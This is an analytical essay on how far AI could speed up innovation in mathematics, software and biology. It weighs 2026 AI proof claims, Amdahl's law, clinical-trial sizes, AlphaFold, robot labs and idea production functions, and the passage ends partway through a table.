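OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

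Checking all 722 manuscripts for those errors would take one person about 14 working years, if a careful reading of each takes 40 hours. Few people can read any particular one, because each requires specialist knowledge. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had been formally verified.

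The quality of the writing varies too. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A mathematician may therefore ignore a correct and important proof because it looks like hundreds of worthless ones.

A proof can also be correct without being new, and Lean doesn't check whether it is new. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a selection of results on long-standing open problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This doesn't make the proofs wrong, but it means the AI contributed less than it first appeared.

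### Proofs that nobody has read

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that two weeks later, five physicists chosen by OpenAI said they were satisfied. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, but said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

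The proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped formulate the problem, believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the problem stayed open mainly because too few people could do the work, and AI can quickly remove that kind of shortage.

In November, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to a known estimate. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

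Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of volunteers compiled the code without errors. They also confirmed with two separate tools that it proved exactly this statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Alpöge doesn't yet fully understand the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out might make "zero sense".

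The table shows how far outsiders had confirmed each result by the end of November 2026.

| Result | Lean proof | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an external force (OpenAI, September) | Yes, but it differs from the paper | Broad agreement that the theorem is correct |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | About 42 per cent of main results | None for the collection as a whole; three withdrawn |
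| Soundness of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI, October) | Yes, about a million lines | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November) | Yes, 17 million lines | Lean and Mathlib communities |
| Navier–Stokes without an external force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, November) | Incomplete, because a numerical certificate was missing | None reported by 22 November |

Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes the last of these claims, which goes further than OpenAI's because no outside force acts on the fluid.

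### More code, but fewer extra releases

The conversion of Bun, mentioned earlier, is an example from software. AI converted all 535,496 lines in 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need about 33 working weeks to read a new version of the same length.

A conversion is an unusually favourable case because developers can test the new program by checking that it gives the same output as the old one for the same input. Somebody inventing a program has no existing version to compare it with. Bun is also a single project that people chose to publicise, so it is evidence that such a result is possible, but not that it is typical.

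Studies of many developers give a better idea of the typical effect. A July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that they submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues usually review before merging it into the main version. The share of requests merged stayed about the same, as did the share later reverted because of problems. This suggests that the number of merged changes also roughly doubled, with no visible loss of quality.

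This is good evidence that the extra code was not just rubbish. But pull requests vary in size, and developers could raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The revert rate also misses faults that nobody has noticed yet, or that developers fix with a further change. The shares of AI-written code that laboratories publish are even less informative, because they only measure who wrote the code.

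Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. If total downloads didn't change, 30 per cent more releases would mean 23 per cent fewer downloads per release.

These figures have limits too. The 180 per cent is a maximum, so the typical gap between coding and releases may be smaller. One release may contain far more improvements than another, and users may take a year to discover a good program. Companies also write a lot of software for internal use, which download figures don't include. Still, downloads are the closest of the three stages to a technology in use, and the study found the smallest effect there.

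### Where the work piles up

Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers can review 25. AI then doubles the team's output to 40. The team can merge only 25 of these a week, 25 per cent more than before, and the other 15 join a queue. After ten weeks, 150 changes are waiting and a new one has to wait six weeks for review, so it takes longer to reach users than it did before the team used AI.

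The developers studied by He and colleagues don't seem to have reached this point, since a steady merge rate means that their reviewers kept up. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's figures, most of the gain disappears later, between writing code and releasing it, and the rest disappears between release and use. The mathematicians facing 722 manuscripts are much more like the overloaded reviewers.

A queue does less harm if reviewers can quickly pick out the best candidates. If the team above merged the best 25 of its 40 changes each week and threw the rest away, its software would improve more than if it merged 25 at random. Mathematicians can similarly start with the manuscripts that have Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced those first.

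Someone also has to choose problems worth solving. A system that can solve a thousand problems a week will soon run out of the ones people have written down and care about. It can easily invent more, but most true statements interest no one. For example, a machine could prove a new fact every second about the digits of powers of 7 without advancing mathematics.

### Automating review, choice and adoption

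Reviewing and choosing problems are also cognitive work. An ASI would by definition do both better than people, so a backlog for human reviewers may only show that developers haven't automated reviewing yet. The Riemann proof supports this argument. Computers checked its 17 million lines in about a day, while a person reading 400 lines an hour would need more than 20 years of full-time work.

AI can also help check whether a paper and its Lean version match. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to find discrepancies in one lemma of the Navier–Stokes paper, and it found the missing derivative in 3 minutes and 24 seconds. They already suspected a problem there, which made the task easier. AI may also be choosing problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts, because the questions were so specialised or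 went against expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

On the other side, Bastounis and colleagues argue that no machine can translate mathematical writing faithfully in every case. They say that resolving its ambiguities is in general even harder than determining whether a program will ever stop, a problem that no general method can solve. But their result concerns all possible texts, and a machine might still translate almost every paper that people write. Human referees have no method that always works either, and they can often ask the author what a sentence means.

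A more practical obstacle is that a computer can only check a result against a standard somebody has set. In the fastest cases, the standard existed before the machine started: the rules of chess, the old version of Bun, and experts' careful statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. With new software, people may not know what they want until they have tried it, and a program can pass every test and still annoy everyone who uses it. A machine could learn to predict their reactions, but it would have to check its predictions with people.

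How quickly a result comes into use depends on who has to use it. Many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so a proof of the hypothesis would establish all of them at once, even if no one understood the proof. Other machines can also build on a Lean proof as soon as it is available. People adopt new tools more slowly. An accountant offered ten better bookkeeping programs in a year will probably learn at most one, and may well keep the one she has.

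## Research that must wait for experiments

A programmer can test a new idea within seconds, but a fruit breeder who crosses two apple varieties has to wait several years for the tree to bear its first apples. A machine that chose the cross a thousand times as fast would still have to wait for the tree. The gain from faster thinking depends mainly on the project's thinking share, which is the fraction of its time spent on thinking.

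### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that the processors can share. The other parts take as long as before, so they soon account for most of the running time. The same reasoning applies to a research project in which a machine speeds up only the thinking.

Suppose a project takes a time T, and p is its thinking share. The thinking then takes pT and the waiting takes (1 − p)T. If the thinking becomes s times as fast, the project takes (1 − p)T + pT/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

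$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Thinking share | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, a machine that thinks ten times as fast provides most of the possible gain, and going from ten times to a thousand times hardly helps. Speeds far beyond ten times help much only in projects that consist almost entirely of thinking. Thinking done while an experiment is running doesn't count towards thinking's share of the time, because it doesn't delay the project.

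The law treats the waiting time as fixed, although a better researcher may find ways to wait less. It also applies only to a single project, so a company may still get more results a year by running more projects at once.

### A drug programme, stage by stage

Drug development is a good test case because its stages are well documented. *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) estimates how long each stage takes in large pharmaceutical companies. The thinking shares in the table are illustrative assumptions.

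| Stage | Years | Assumed thinking share | Years of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 | 40% | 1.8 |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Phase 1 trial, mainly for safety | 1.5 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Phase 2 trial, for first signs of benefit | 2.5 | 10% | 0.25 |
| Phase 3 trial, to confirm the benefit | 2.5 | 10% | 0.25 |
| Official review and launch | 1.5 | 60% | 0.9 |
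| Whole programme | 13.5 | 26% | 3.45 |

With these shares, a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast shortens the programme from 13.5 years to about 10, making it 1.3 times as fast. Other assumptions would change this figure but not raise it dramatically. Even if the first and last stages took no time, the tests and trials would still take 7.5 years, and the programme would be 1.8 times as fast.

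However, a machine could also reduce the share of drugs that fail, without shortening any stage. By the same estimates, only about 12 per cent of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market, and about two-thirds of those that enter phase 2 fail there. If a machine chose molecules so well that 24 per cent succeeded, companies would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials. This would raise the innovation rate more than the three and a half years saved by faster thinking.

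### How many patients a trial needs

Trials take a long time partly because chance affects who falls ill. Suppose 10 per cent of patients on the standard treatment have a heart attack within five years, and a new drug would reduce this to 8 per cent. In a small trial, luck could easily hide this difference or produce one where none exists. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of patients they need in each group is then

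$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.08 \times 0.92)}{(0.10-0.08)^2} \approx 3{,}200$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by luck, and the denominator is the square of the difference between the two rates. The trial therefore needs about 6,400 patients, and researchers must follow each one for five years. A machine might predict with confidence much earlier that the drug works, but doctors and regulators would want a reason to trust the prediction.

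The size of the trial depends heavily on how good the drug is. If the drug reduced heart attacks from 10 to 5 per cent, the trial would need about 430 patients in each group, or about 130 if it reduced them to 2 per cent. So a researcher who found much better drugs would also need much smaller trials.

Clever design can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose researchers could identify patients with a 40 per cent risk of a heart attack and enrol only those. If the drug again prevented a fifth of the heart attacks, the trial would need about 560 patients in each group instead of 3,200.

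Researchers can also save time by enrolling more people. If the heart attacks are spread evenly over the five years and the drug works from the first day, a trial with about 17,000 patients in each group could detect the same benefit in one year. But it would miss any side effect that appears only in the fourth year.

Genewein and colleagues include such delays among the fundamental limits of ASI. They point out that experiments must run in real time when no computer can simulate them precisely enough, as with some experiments on the weather, living organisms and economies. They list a separate limit on manipulating matter, because building things takes time, energy and materials however intelligent the builder is. We can't work out how long a discovery will take from these limits alone, because we would also need to know how many experiments it requires.

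### How much can thinking replace?

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, that people who expect a superintelligence to solve everything at once confuse intelligence with work. He called the belief that thinking alone can solve problems "thinkism".

Kelly was responding to a scenario in which a new AI works out within hours how artificial proteins fold and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly thought not much would happen on the day after such an AI appeared. He argued that no intelligence could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet and experiments on living things take days, months or years to produce it. Similarly, he wrote that physicists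 a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly is right that nobody can analyse data that don't exist, but "nothing new" goes too far, because people often overlook things in the data they already have. He also suggested that thinking may be only a small part of science, but didn't try to measure how small. His essay is a good argument against instant results, but not against research that goes ten times as fast, and he hoped that a superintelligence would significantly speed up discovery.

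Four months earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, had argued in *That Alien Message* that people learn very little of what they could from their data. In his story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. The people of Earth, who are much cleverer than we are, receive about four million bits in a month and a half and then nothing for ten years. By studying this pattern and later ones, they work out much of the physics of the universe the patterns come from.

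Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not its leading one, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepted that each additional bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But even within this limit, twenty yes-or-no answers can be enough to pick out one possibility in a million, and a photograph can contain millions of bits.

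A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that most of those bits are about the wrong things. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. A video of them falling side by side seems to count against Newton's theory, because both accelerate downwards without visibly moving towards each other. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind. The evidence for general relativity came from centuries of observations of Mercury's orbit and from photographs of a solar eclipse.

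titotal illustrated the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics, made without any law of gravity. A machine that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures.

This seems a convincing answer to the idea that a superintelligence could establish the laws of physics from a few frames. It is a weaker answer to what Yudkowsky literally wrote, which is that relativity would be one hypothesis among others. Including the right hypothesis early is useful because it shows which experiments are worth doing. Yudkowsky also accepted that a bit provides no information about anything it isn't correlated with, and titotal thinks an AI could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did with the same experimental results. They disagree mostly about how much information ordinary observations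 contain. In medicine there is good reason to side with titotal, since a million photographs of healthy people would reveal very little about which drug slows Alzheimer's disease.

### Four ways to shorten the wait

Even when experiments are unavoidable, a better researcher can choose more informative ones. Suppose a single break in the wire has put out a string of 64 lamps. An electrician who tests the sections one by one from the end will need about 32 tests on average. If she instead checks whether current reaches the middle, and keeps halving the part that contains the break, she needs six. No intelligence could do better on average with yes-or-no tests unless it had some idea where the break was, because each test rules out half of the possibilities at best. Real experiments usually need more repetition because their results are noisy.

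She could also test every section at once, if she had enough meters, and finish in a single round. This uses about ten times as many tests to save five rounds of waiting. Parallel experiments work well when there is enough money, equipment and material, but a disease that affects only 300 people has too few patients for fifty trials. In AI research, the scarce resource is often computing power. Parallel work also stops helping when each experiment depends on the result of the last, as when a breeder who wants the grandchildren of a cross has to grow the children first.

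A third way is to replace experiments with simulations. Aircraft engineers can reject hundreds of wing shapes on a computer and build only the most promising, because they understand airflow well enough. A simulated liver is much less reliable, since nobody knows everything that happens in a real one. Kelly pointed out that researchers have to test a simulation against the real process, which takes as long as that process does. So simulations save the most time when the new case resembles many old ones. For a drug that works in a completely new way, researchers may have little to check the simulation against.

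Better instruments can shorten experiments by speeding up measurement. The Human Genome Project took 13 years, from 1990 to 2003, to read most of the human genome, and in 2022 a team at Stanford University read a patient's genome in just over five hours. But faster instruments don't speed up the process being measured, such as the growth of a tumour. New instruments also have to be built, and although a superintelligence might design a better collider within a day, people or robots would still have to dig the tunnel for it.

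### Amodei's forecast for biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei takes a middle position between instant transformation and almost no effect. He starts from the economic idea that the return to one input depends on the others available. For example, an air force with too few planes gains nothing from hiring more pilots. He suggests considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He expects a lack of other inputs to limit AI at first, but expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. How far it can do so across a field depends on how easily thinking can replace the other inputs.

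He guesses that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He bases this on his claim that more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could be made at least ten times as often.

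Amodei gives several reasons. The same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Successful projects are often small and cheap. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could work on them at the same time. The discoveries also often come years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

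CRISPR is a good example of wasted thinking time, but faster thinking would have shortened only part of its development. Researchers first described the repeats in 1987 and showed in 2012 that they could be used to cut chosen DNA. Regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy 11 years later, in 2023. If a superintelligence had saved all of the first 25 years, the whole process would still have taken 11 years instead of 36, which is about three times as fast rather than ten.

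Amdahl's law leads to a similar conclusion. If thinking takes 30% of the time in a biology project, faster thinking alone can make the project at most about 1.4 times as fast. To make each project ten times as fast, researchers would also have to cut the waiting to about a seventh. Amodei imagines AI doing more than thinking faster. It would be a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments and invents new methods, so it would use all four ways of shortening the wait. He also relies on running many projects in parallel, which increases the number of results per year without making any single project ten times as fast.

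Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, which is at least as fast on average. His reason is that experiments have a delay that nobody can remove. If a discovery needs three successive rounds of experiments and each takes a year, no number of machines can make it in one year. In three years, however, machines could make a thousand such discoveries in parallel, provided the discoveries are independent and there are enough laboratories.

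Amodei blames the length of clinical trials largely on drugs that barely work, although he thinks bureaucracy also adds unnecessary delay. The calculation above supports him, since a drug that prevents most heart attacks needs a far smaller trial than one that prevents a fifth of them. He cites the unusually effective mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, though he thinks about two months would have been possible.

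The vaccines are also an extreme case of thinking taking up little of the total time. Moderna and its partners settled their vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Given the research already done on earlier viruses, designing it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. The main trial had about 30,000 volunteers and had to continue until enough of them had caught the virus, so its length depended partly on how fast the epidemic spread. Finishing in two months would have required a different kind of evidence, such as results from deliberately infecting volunteers, or a decision to accept less evidence.

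A tenfold increase in basic discoveries seems possible if AI is as capable as Amodei assumes. A tenfold increase in new treatments within five years is harder to believe, because discoveries made in the fourth year would still need trials in the fifth. Amodei's ten-year version is much easier to defend.

### From AlphaFold to new drugs

DeepMind's AlphaFold shows how much AI can speed up one step of research. In 2020, its second version predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. Such an experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold often takes minutes or hours. By July 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

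AlphaFold is probably the best example of a computer replacing experiments, but it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had determined experimentally over five decades. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, which is where one would expect this method to stop working.

Drug development has not sped up nearly as much. Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Demis Hassabis, who also runs Isomorphic, said in January 2025 that he hoped to have drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026. A protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that sticks to it, but it doesn't show whether blocking the protein helps patients or whether the molecule damages their livers.

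It is also too early to judge AlphaFold by the number of approved drugs. At the pace in the table above, a programme that began in July 2021, when the first large set of predictions came out, would bring a drug to market around the end of 2034. Even at twice that pace, it would take until 2028.

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is further along. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein to attack, TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A Small-Molecule TNIK Inhibitor Targets Fibrosis in Preclinical and Clinical Models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to having a molecule ready for safety tests, compared with 4.5 years in the table. Saving three years would shorten a typical programme from 13.5 years to 10.5, making it about 1.3 times as fast. The comparison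 is rough, because it sets a success that a company chose to publicise against an average from more than a decade earlier.

Testing the molecule in trials then took longer than designing it. Insilico announced the molecule in February 2021, and Xu, Ren and colleagues published the results of a phase 2a trial in June 2025, in *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The trial gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The results are promising, but the groups were small, the margins of error overlapped, and the trial was meant mainly to test safety. Only a larger and longer trial can show whether the drug slows the disease.

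### A laboratory run by robots

Robots may be able to carry out experiments faster than people. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials*. Software chose recipes for inorganic compounds, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a program used X-ray measurements to identify the products. When a recipe failed, the software proposed another. The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

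In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues reviewed the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. They found that the automatic X-ray analysis was often unreliable, and that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which the atoms are mixed in a less orderly way than in the targets. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, accepted that a person could analyse the samples more carefully, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

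The A-Lab showed that robots can make and measure samples day and night with little help. It still counts against the claim of faster innovation, because the innovation rate includes only results that are new and checked, and the critics found none. The mistakes were in interpreting the measurements, which is cognitive work. A superintelligence should by definition do this better than people, so the failure reflects the limits of 2023 software more than those of robot laboratories in general.

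### The enzyme system of September 2026

A more recent case combines a very fast search with ordinary laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) presents the first results from a biology group the company formed that spring. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 AI agents searched a DNA sequence database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and selected 20 for closer study. Anthropic estimates that this would have taken an expert weeks or months.

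One agent noticed a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic says Claude was apparently the first to recognise the larger system, which includes the repeats and a second protein of unknown function. Anthropic calls the system ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases".

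As with the Navier–Stokes proof, the search was fast mainly because many agents worked at once. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that the agents processed 210 million tokens. If all 950 agents worked for the full 21 hours, each processed fewer than three tokens a second, which is slower than a person reads.

The headline about a gene-editing tool overstates the finding. Human scientists in Anthropic's laboratory made the system and confirmed that it produces short RNA molecules, and the company says its first experiments suggest the system might be programmable, as CRISPR is. But nobody knows yet what it does in nature, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic released them. Feng Zhang of MIT, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in comments that Anthropic published. Amodei described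 the finding as preliminary.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, doubts that Claude made the discovery independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found by themselves. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

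Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists can't access them. Both accounts could be true, because Mestre's group hadn't published its findings and two teams can notice the same pattern in public data. Amodei also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system. This makes it more plausible that several teams could have made such a discovery around that time, but it doesn't show where Claude got the idea.

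Even on Anthropic's account, Claude's 21 hours aren't comparable with the Copenhagen group's four years, because they cover only the search, while the four years include laboratory analysis and presumably other projects. Suppose the search would have taken an expert two months, and finding out what ART does takes two years of experiments. Doing the search in a day would shorten the project from 26 months to about 24, making it about 1.08 times as fast.

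But agents could search a different family of enzymes every day and find 20 new leads each time. If the laboratory can test only one lead a month, the rest will pile up. The agents could pick the best leads to test, but they would need the results of earlier experiments to learn how.

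## Diminishing returns and missing inputs across a field

Even if every project in a field gets shorter, the field may not progress faster, because each new result can take more work than the last. In the 1940s and 1950s, microbiologists found many of the first antibiotics by testing substances that soil bacteria produce. Later searches kept turning up the same substances, so a chemist can expect far fewer new antibiotics from a thousand soil samples today than in 1950. A machine that tested samples ten times as fast might only restore the old rate of discovery.

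A field can also have plenty of researchers but too little of something else, such as telescope time or patients with a rare disease. Economists have simple formulas for both problems, and much of the disagreement about how far AI could speed up innovation is about the values of three numbers in them.

### The idea production function

Economists often describe progress with an "idea production function":

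$$\text{growth of knowledge} = \theta \, S^{\lambda} \, A^{-\beta}$$

- The growth of knowledge is the percentage by which A rises in a year.
- A is the stock of knowledge, measured by what it lets people do, such as how many transistors they can fit on a chip.
- S is research effort, usually expressed as a number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) describes the duplication penalty. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, perhaps because two teams test the same alloy without knowing about each other.
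- β (beta) describes how quickly research gets harder as knowledge grows. If β is 0, it doesn't get harder at all. If β is 1, each doubling of knowledge halves the growth that the same effort achieves.
- θ (theta) is a constant that differs from field to field.

A positive β doesn't necessarily mean that researchers achieve less than they used to. Suppose wheat breeders raise yields by 100 kilograms a hectare every year. This is growth of 5 per cent when the yield is 2,000 kilograms, but only 2.5 per cent when it reaches 4,000 kilograms. β is 1 in this case. Absolute improvements shrink only when β is above 1.

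For knowledge to keep growing at a steady rate, research effort has to grow β/λ times as fast as knowledge does. If β is 3 and λ is 1, for example, effort has to grow by about 3 per cent a year for knowledge to grow by 1 per cent a year. If effort stays the same, the growth of knowledge slows.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence that research gets harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It compared research effort with progress in various industries, products and firms, and found that effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Its most famous example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sustaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The blog Nintil mentions a later study that applied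 the same method outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

Chip research gets harder slowly, despite the eighteen-fold rise in the number of researchers needed. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the roughly four decades covered, so each doubling required only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. If λ is 1, this means a β of about 0.2. For the economy as a whole, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use values equivalent to a λ of 1 and a β of 3, which they take from Bloom and colleagues. With those values, the economy needs eight times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate each time knowledge doubles.

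Genewein and colleagues reply that increasing the number of researchers 18-fold is easy once they are AI systems. A company could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by interrupting other work, or within weeks by installing more computers. They estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the number of artificial researchers could grow 18-fold in about 15 months, while the number of human chip researchers took more than forty years to grow that much.

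They say this would cost no more than before, but admit that the tenfold figure includes growing investment in hardware. They estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year. At that rate, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many copies after about 25 months. This is still very fast, so the correction hardly weakens their reply.

A more serious problem is that the figure of 18 reflects spending on laboratories and machines as well as people, because Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. A company that copies its AI researchers 18 times multiplies the thinking but not the machines that etch the chips. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only the cognitive side of research.

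Suppose, though, that researchers were the only input needed, and that their number rose 18-fold overnight and then stayed constant. Progress on chips would at first be 18 times as fast, but would slow down as the remaining problems got harder. With a β of 0.2 and a λ of 1, the next 42 years' worth of doublings would take about 14 years, which is three times as fast on average. Even this assumes that the doublings are physically possible, which is doubtful because parts of today's transistors are only a few dozen atoms wide.

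Another weakness of the measurements is that a history of steady growth reveals only the ratio of β to λ. A λ of 1 and a β of 3 fit the record of the whole economy as well as a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.5. The predictions from the two pairs differ when the number of researchers increases suddenly, because the duplication penalty then matters much more. No economy has ever had an 18-fold increase in researchers in a year, so there is little evidence about which pair is right.

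### Numbers and speed

If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make only ten times as much progress, because the square root of 100 is 10. If instead the whole research process, including experiments, ran a hundred times as fast, a year's worth of discoveries would take less than four days.

Making researchers faster helps more than adding researchers because each step can build on the last, while researchers working at the same time can't learn from each other's results until later and may make the same mistakes.

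We don't know what λ would be for machines. Some of the penalty among people may exist because a field that hires more researchers has to accept less talented ones. This wouldn't happen with copies of a machine, which are all equally good. But copies are more likely than people to have the same idea at the same time, which would increase the penalty.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, Jones (2026) described an optimistic scenario in which billions of virtual research assistants run a hundred times as fast as people. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the researchers at a hundred times the speed would make a thousand times the progress. This holds only if every part of research speeds up. That is nearly true in pure mathematics, but chemical reactions would take as long for a virtual chemist as for a human one.

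### When only thinking speeds up

To work out what happens when thinking becomes abundant and experiments don't, economists split research effort into two inputs. L is the amount of thinking and K is the amount of experimental resources, such as laboratories, instruments and test subjects. A common way to combine them is the constant-elasticity function:

$$S = \left( a \, L^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}} + (1-a) \, K^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}} \right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma - 1}}$$

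Here a is the weight of thinking, between 0 and 1, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If experiments become 1 per cent more expensive relative to thinking, researchers who spend efficiently will use about σ per cent fewer experiments for each unit of thinking. The elasticity is zero for wheels and frames in a bicycle factory, because neither can replace the other, and high for butter and margarine in a bakery, because a baker can easily swap them.

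Suppose thinking and experiments have equal weights and the elasticity is 0.5. The exponents inside the bracket are then −1, and the function becomes

$$S = \frac{2LK}{L+K}$$

If L and K are both 1, S is 1. If L rises to 1,000 and K stays at 1, S is 2,000 divided by 1,001, or just under 2, so a thousand times as much thinking less than doubles research effort. The formula for S is the same as Amdahl's law for a project with a thinking share of one half. With a λ of 0.5, the growth of knowledge would rise by only about 40 per cent.

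The table shows how much research effort increases at other elasticities when only thinking increases, again with equal weights.

| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
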